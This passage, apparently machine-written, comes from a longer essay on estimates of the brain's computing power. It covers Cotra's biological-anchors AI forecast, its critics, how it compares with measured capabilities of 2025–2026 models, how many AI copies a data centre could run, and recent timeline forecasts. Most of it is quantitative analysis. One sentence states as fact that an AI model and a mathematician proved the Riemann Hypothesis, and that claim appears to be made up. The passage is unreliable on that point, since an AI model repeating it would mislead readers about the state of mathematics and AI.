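| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 |

A higher estimate for the human brain raises the lifetime and genome anchors only in proportion. It doesn't change the evolution anchor, because Cotra based that anchor on worms, assigning each about 10^4 FLOP/s based on its roughly 7,500 synapses.

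But accepting 10^26 FLOP/s for people while keeping 10^4 for worms would be inconsistent. At 10^26 FLOP/s each, the seven billion people in Cotra's calculation would perform 7 × 10^44 FLOPs in 32 years, thousands of times her total for all of evolution. Hameroff's argument also applies to any cell with microtubules. If each of a nematode's 302 neurons performs 10^15 operations per second, the worm performs 3 × 10^17 per second, the same as 3,000 V100 processors. The evolution anchor would then rise to about 3 × 10^54 FLOPs.

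The probabilities would have to change too. Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor mainly because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model. With a brain estimate of 10^21, the anchor would imply 10^33 FLOPs, which nobody could have afforded, so this objection would no longer apply. Someone who accepts a very high brain estimate should therefore give the lifetime anchor more weight, which partly offsets the increase in the other rows.

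For the formula, Cotra needs an estimate like Carlsmith's, of how much computation is enough to perform the tasks, rather than a count of what tubulins do. To justify the last column of the table, someone would have to show that no network using less than 10^26 FLOP/s could match human abilities, which is much harder than showing that microtubules compute.

Cotra gave a 20% probability that training would take more computation than the long-horizon anchor suggests, and one reason she mentions is that the brain may be much more powerful than we think.

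### When someone could afford it

To turn training compute into a date, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Spending on a single training run would grow until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output.

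These limits make a high brain estimate more serious than a delay. In 2020 a dollar bought at most about 10^17 FLOPs, and 1% of American output was about $200 billion. If computing becomes a million times cheaper, the most anyone could buy is:

(2 × 10^11 dollars) × 10^17 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^34 FLOPs

Economic growth might add a factor of ten by 2100. With a brain estimate of 10^15, this is enough for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon medians without any better algorithms. With 10^21, it is enough only for the lifetime anchor, and the short-horizon median would require algorithms to become millions of times more efficient. With 10^26, it would barely be enough for the lifetime anchor without Cotra's allowances, and not enough for anything else in the table.

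In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized her original results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Epoch AI lists the modelled probabilities as 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. These probabilities depend heavily on the inputs. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess of 18% for 2036 falls to 2% with her conservative inputs and rises to 45% with her aggressive ones. She called the numbers "very much in flux" when she released the work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*.

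Judging by Carlsmith's credences, the highest brain estimates should have only a modest effect on these dates. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the brain estimate exceeds 10^21, that this would rule out transformative AI before 2100, and that Cotra overlooked it completely. Her 47% probability of transformative AI by 2050 would then fall to about 42%. A much larger change would require far more confidence in sub-neuronal computing than Carlsmith had.

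### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejected the whole approach. He argued that machines need not use computation the way brains do, so the brain's processing power is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. He expected researchers to find methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

Earlier forecasts based on biology had mostly given dates that were too early, but Yudkowsky thought Cotra's was too late. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about the dispute, he thought Moravec had erred by ignoring training. If he had to choose an anchor for training, he would put it between a human childhood and evolution. Cotra's estimates for those two are 10^24 and 10^41 FLOPs, a range too wide to yield a useful date.

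Cotra's defenders replied that much of this criticism was aimed at claims she hadn't made. She had estimated when one brute-force method would become affordable, without predicting that researchers would use it. Epoch AI describes the result as a possible "soft upper bound" on the date, since a cleverer method could succeed sooner. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, but only if the brain estimate isn't much too low. With a brain estimate of 10^21, the brute-force method might never become affordable, in which case it would set no upper bound.

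Yudkowsky's objection also undermines the argument that sub-neuronal processing delays AI. If machines can reach human abilities by using computation differently, it doesn't matter whether a neuron performs a thousand operations per second or 10^15.

### How the forecast has held up

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with real data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies his findings to Cotra's forecast.

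Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly accurately, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they had been tripling in efficiency. She had relied mostly on a study of image-recognition programs, which measured how much less computation it took to match a result from 2012. Progress on that old and easy target was much slower than at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Combining all of these trends, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold each year, while Crox found that it was growing 10.7-fold. When he put the new figures into Davidson's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

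*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Yudkowsky was half right. The new kind of method he expected hasn't appeared, and progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power, as Cotra assumed. But he also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods worked quickly or because researchers found better ones, and it now looks likely that existing methods will work quickly.

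The same retrospective calls the short horizon refuted because AI systems can already do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds, yet still aren't as capable as people. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon with the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. Her horizon is the time it takes to tell whether a change in training helped. She expected some models trained with short horizons to manage longer tasks, so their success doesn't count against the short-horizon anchor.

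Other critics had noticed that the result depended on a few inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly repackaged the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that her figure for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament and finds that their results differ largely because they assume different rates of change in the price of computing.

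We can use the two growth rates to see how long a higher brain estimate would delay the three brain-sized anchors, if growth never ran into a limit:

| Brain estimate | Increase in training compute | Delay at 3.6-fold growth per year | Delay at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3 × 10^5 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^10 | 19 years | 10 years |
| 10^26 | 6 × 10^19 | 36 years | 19 years |

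The last column is too optimistic for large increases, because spending can't keep multiplying every year for decades. But the error in Cotra's figure for algorithms shows how much a growth rate can matter. Over 30 years, a 30% annual improvement makes algorithms about 2,600 times more efficient, while a tripling every year makes them about 2 × 10^14 times more efficient. These differ by a factor of nearly 10^11, slightly more than the effect of raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^21.

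## What present AI systems show about the computation needed

In 2020 Cotra had to guess how large a network would need to be to match people. Companies have since built networks that can do hours of programming and parts of scientific research, so we can compare the computation these systems use with the estimates for the brain.

The units in these networks are simpler than those in a neuron-level model, because they don't fire spikes. If a network of such units can do a task that people do, the task doesn't require any process inside the neuron, even if the brain uses one.

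### What it takes to run and train a model

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters:

4.9 × 10^10 parameters × 2 FLOPs ≈ 10^11 FLOPs per token

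At 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone talks, the model needs about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the neuron-level range. Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word and a conversational speed of 200 words per minute, or about seven tokens per second. At that speed the model needs 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of what a V100 processor provides.

This leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Models also often write out long reasoning before they answer. But even a model that writes a million tokens to finish a task uses only about 10^17 FLOPs. A brain that performed 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much in 100 seconds, and one that performed 10^21 FLOP/s would do it in a ten-thousandth of a second.

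Mistral Large 4 isn't the strongest model, and the companies that make the strongest ones mostly keep the models' sizes secret. Still, these models can't use anywhere near as much computation as the sub-neuronal estimates call for. To use 10^21 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, a model would need 5 × 10^18 active parameters. The mathematician Ernesto Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, puts the largest current networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, at least five million times too few.

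Training takes far more computation. Epoch AI's largest published estimate is 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, for xAI's model Grok 4. Spread over the 32 years of the lifetime anchor, that comes to:

5 × 10^26 FLOPs ÷ 10^9 seconds = 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as a brain performs by age 32. If a brain performs 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure implied by the seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron, training took about 1/4,000 as much computation as the brain performs by that age. At Hameroff's 10^26 FLOP/s, the fraction is one in 200 million. Newer systems may have used more computation than Grok 4, but they would need to have used thousands of times more to change this comparison much.

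Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by the speed of speech and gets about 6 joules per word, while language models on current chips use less. The comparison is rough because the brain also runs the body while a person talks.

### What the models can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks and gave the same tasks to models.

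Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that in January she predicted the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she writes, this already seemed much too conservative. She made the forecast by extending the trend in time horizons instead of starting from an estimate of the brain's computation.

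Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long and the newest models can do nearly all the shorter ones. METR also guessed how long people would need for many of the longest tasks instead of timing them.

Even accurate time horizons would be hard to extrapolate. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

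ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to discover how each one works. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 99.9% that month with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

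The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. The difference between the two scores is also informative because the same network produced both. Better handling of the network's working memory closed nearly all of the remaining gap without any change to its units.

### Where they fall short

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from nearly five hours to 27 minutes if we require it to succeed 80% of the time, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Some drop is inevitable, since a long task gives a model more chances to go wrong. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, we would expect:

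289 minutes × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 93 minutes

The actual figure is less than a third of that, so the model must also fail some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

Real work is harder for AI systems than tests are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at the company's research tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure for Google's agents is nine minutes.

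Models are also weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. In November METR published a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

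The largest measurable gap is in learning. By Mordecki's estimate, a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, while the largest models train on about 10^13 words or tokens, at least 10,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, and they start with advantages from evolution. Olin-Ammentorp finds a similar gap in energy. A human body uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly what it takes to train a model with ten billion parameters, while training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours.

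Physical tasks are difficult partly because of how chips store information. A chip spends much of its time and energy moving a model's parameters out of memory. Companies reduce this overhead by batching, which means loading the parameters once and using them to answer many people's requests together. Larger batches use less energy per token but make everyone wait longer. A robot reacting to a falling cup can't wait for other requests, so it loses most of the saving. The brain responds quickly without batching, and it can learn from the event immediately, while most models learn only during training. More FLOP/s alone would not solve either problem. Olin-Ammentorp recommends cheaper memory close to the processor and new ways of learning on the spot.

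### Whether processes inside neurons explain the gaps

The models' successes are strong evidence that a machine can do many hours of skilled programming with far less than 10^21 FLOP/s. A program may not need to reproduce the computation in dendrites to write code, even if that computation is important to human programmers.

Someone who believes in sub-neuronal computing could reply that the models learned from text people wrote, and that a brain may need far more computation to discover a method than a network needs to imitate it, much as finding a proof takes more effort than copying one. This objection is reasonable for any test that a model could pass by recombining what it has read. It is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, whose environments are new to the model, and for original work in mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

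The extra processes inside neurons might instead explain what models still can't do. Learning is the most plausible example, because many of these processes seem to control how synapses change. But Carlsmith estimates that Benna and Fusi's more complex model of a synapse takes only 2 to 30 times as much computation as a simple one. Even if machines need something similar to learn from a few examples, the estimate for the brain might rise tenfold, and nothing here suggests a millionfold increase.

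The gaps also have simpler explanations. Developers train models most heavily on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics, so we should expect models to be worse at judging research ideas. Their weakness in physical tasks may come from limited memory and delays. Several gaps have also narrowed quickly while the units stayed simple. Processes inside neurons would be the best explanation only if the gap in learning persisted as networks of simple units grew and their training improved, and if richer units closed it. In Spieler and colleagues' experiments, networks did best with units of intermediate complexity. This suggests that somewhat richer units could help, but it doesn't show that simple ones can't catch up.

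### How many workers a data centre could run

Estimates of the brain's processing power also help predict how fast a singularity could go once it started. Good's intelligence explosion would be faster if a company could run thousands of machine researchers than if it could barely run one. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total. The table divides this total by the FLOP/s each machine researcher would need.

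| What each copy runs | FLOP/s per copy | Copies on 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens per second | 10^13 | 20 million |
| A brain at Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10^15 | 200,000 |
| A brain at the top of the neuron-level range | 10^17 | 2,000 |
| A brain at 10^18, from the smallest network that imitates one cell | 10^18 | 200 |
| A brain at 2 × 10^21, from the seven-layer network | 2 × 10^21 | A tenth of one |
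| A brain at Hameroff's count of tubulins | 10^26 | Two millionths of one |

The lower rows would be a real limit for a whole brain emulation, which can't safely leave out details that nobody understands. If an emulation takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, one copy needs two million chips. Going from a tenth of a brain to 200,000 brains for the same money takes 21 doublings, or 28 years at sixteen months each.

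The start would also be more gradual if a high estimate is correct. If emulation needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips will probably be ready before anyone can scan a brain, and the first successful scan could run in thousands of copies at once. If it needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the scan might be ready first, and the first emulation could not run until there was enough hardware for one copy.

The limit doesn't apply to AI systems that don't copy a brain, because we can directly measure how much computation they use. Even if tubulins performed 10^26 operations per second, Mistral Large 4 would still need 10^11 FLOPs per token.

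Suppose, though, that a machine needed as much computation as a brain, both to run and to learn. If running it takes b FLOP/s, 32 years of learning takes 10^9 × b FLOPs. To finish training in four months, or about 10^7 seconds, a company needs enough chips to perform 100 × b FLOP/s. After training, the same chips can run 100 copies. That number doesn't depend on b, so a higher estimate of the brain's computation would delay the first such machine but not reduce the number of copies available when it arrived. If machines needed a thousand times more training than people, the company would need a thousand times more chips to finish in the same time, and could then run 100,000 copies.

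The 20 million copies in the first row of the table can't be counted as 20 million researchers, because the figure assumes that every chip runs at full speed, which memory usually prevents, and because producing tokens isn't the same as completing a day's work. A more realistic measure is how much work agents complete. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices, so cost already limits how many agents people use.

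*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. It projects hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, and considers demand more likely than computing power to limit their number. That conclusion depends on low running costs. If each system needed 10^21 FLOP/s, such numbers would be infeasible.

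### What recent forecasts use instead of brain estimates

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, used to base its forecasts on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of this approach huge. They wanted to predict when a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding, but nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to.

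In August they added AI companies' revenue and uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers work, as two other measures. They prefer uplift. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help, so going from 1.2 to 1.4 counts as one doubling.

In November the group moved its forecast forward sharply. All the contributors to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group used several methods:

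| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the latest estimate of AI's effect on progress | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending uplift as researchers report it | Mid-2028 |

These methods mostly assume that a short, recent trend will continue, and none of them is based on the brain. The earliest date also depends heavily on a single report from METR.

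For that report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index of test scores and were now gaining about 29. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the extra speed. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, that makes:

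1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

This matches the AI Futures Project's reading that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

METR itself points out weaknesses in the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the increase ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR determined the cause.

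Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If the staff were right and progress only doubled, something other than their work must be limiting progress, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but wasn't confident. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

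The evidence from OpenAI is less dramatic. iXBT reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of a similar index. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also say that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

Naam thinks the fast forecasts mistake performance on tests for performance on real work. Estimates that extend METR's trend put the 80% horizon at 33 times what he finds inside OpenAI and 41 times what he finds at Google. He acknowledges that an exponential trend can close such a gap in five or six doublings, but he finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other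 inputs may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only one such explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training.

The success rate in Naam's data can stay flat while the agents get better if people give them harder tasks each month. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different work as the models improve. But the data measure work that researchers actually need done, so forecasters who rely on tests have to explain why test results are so different.

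In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
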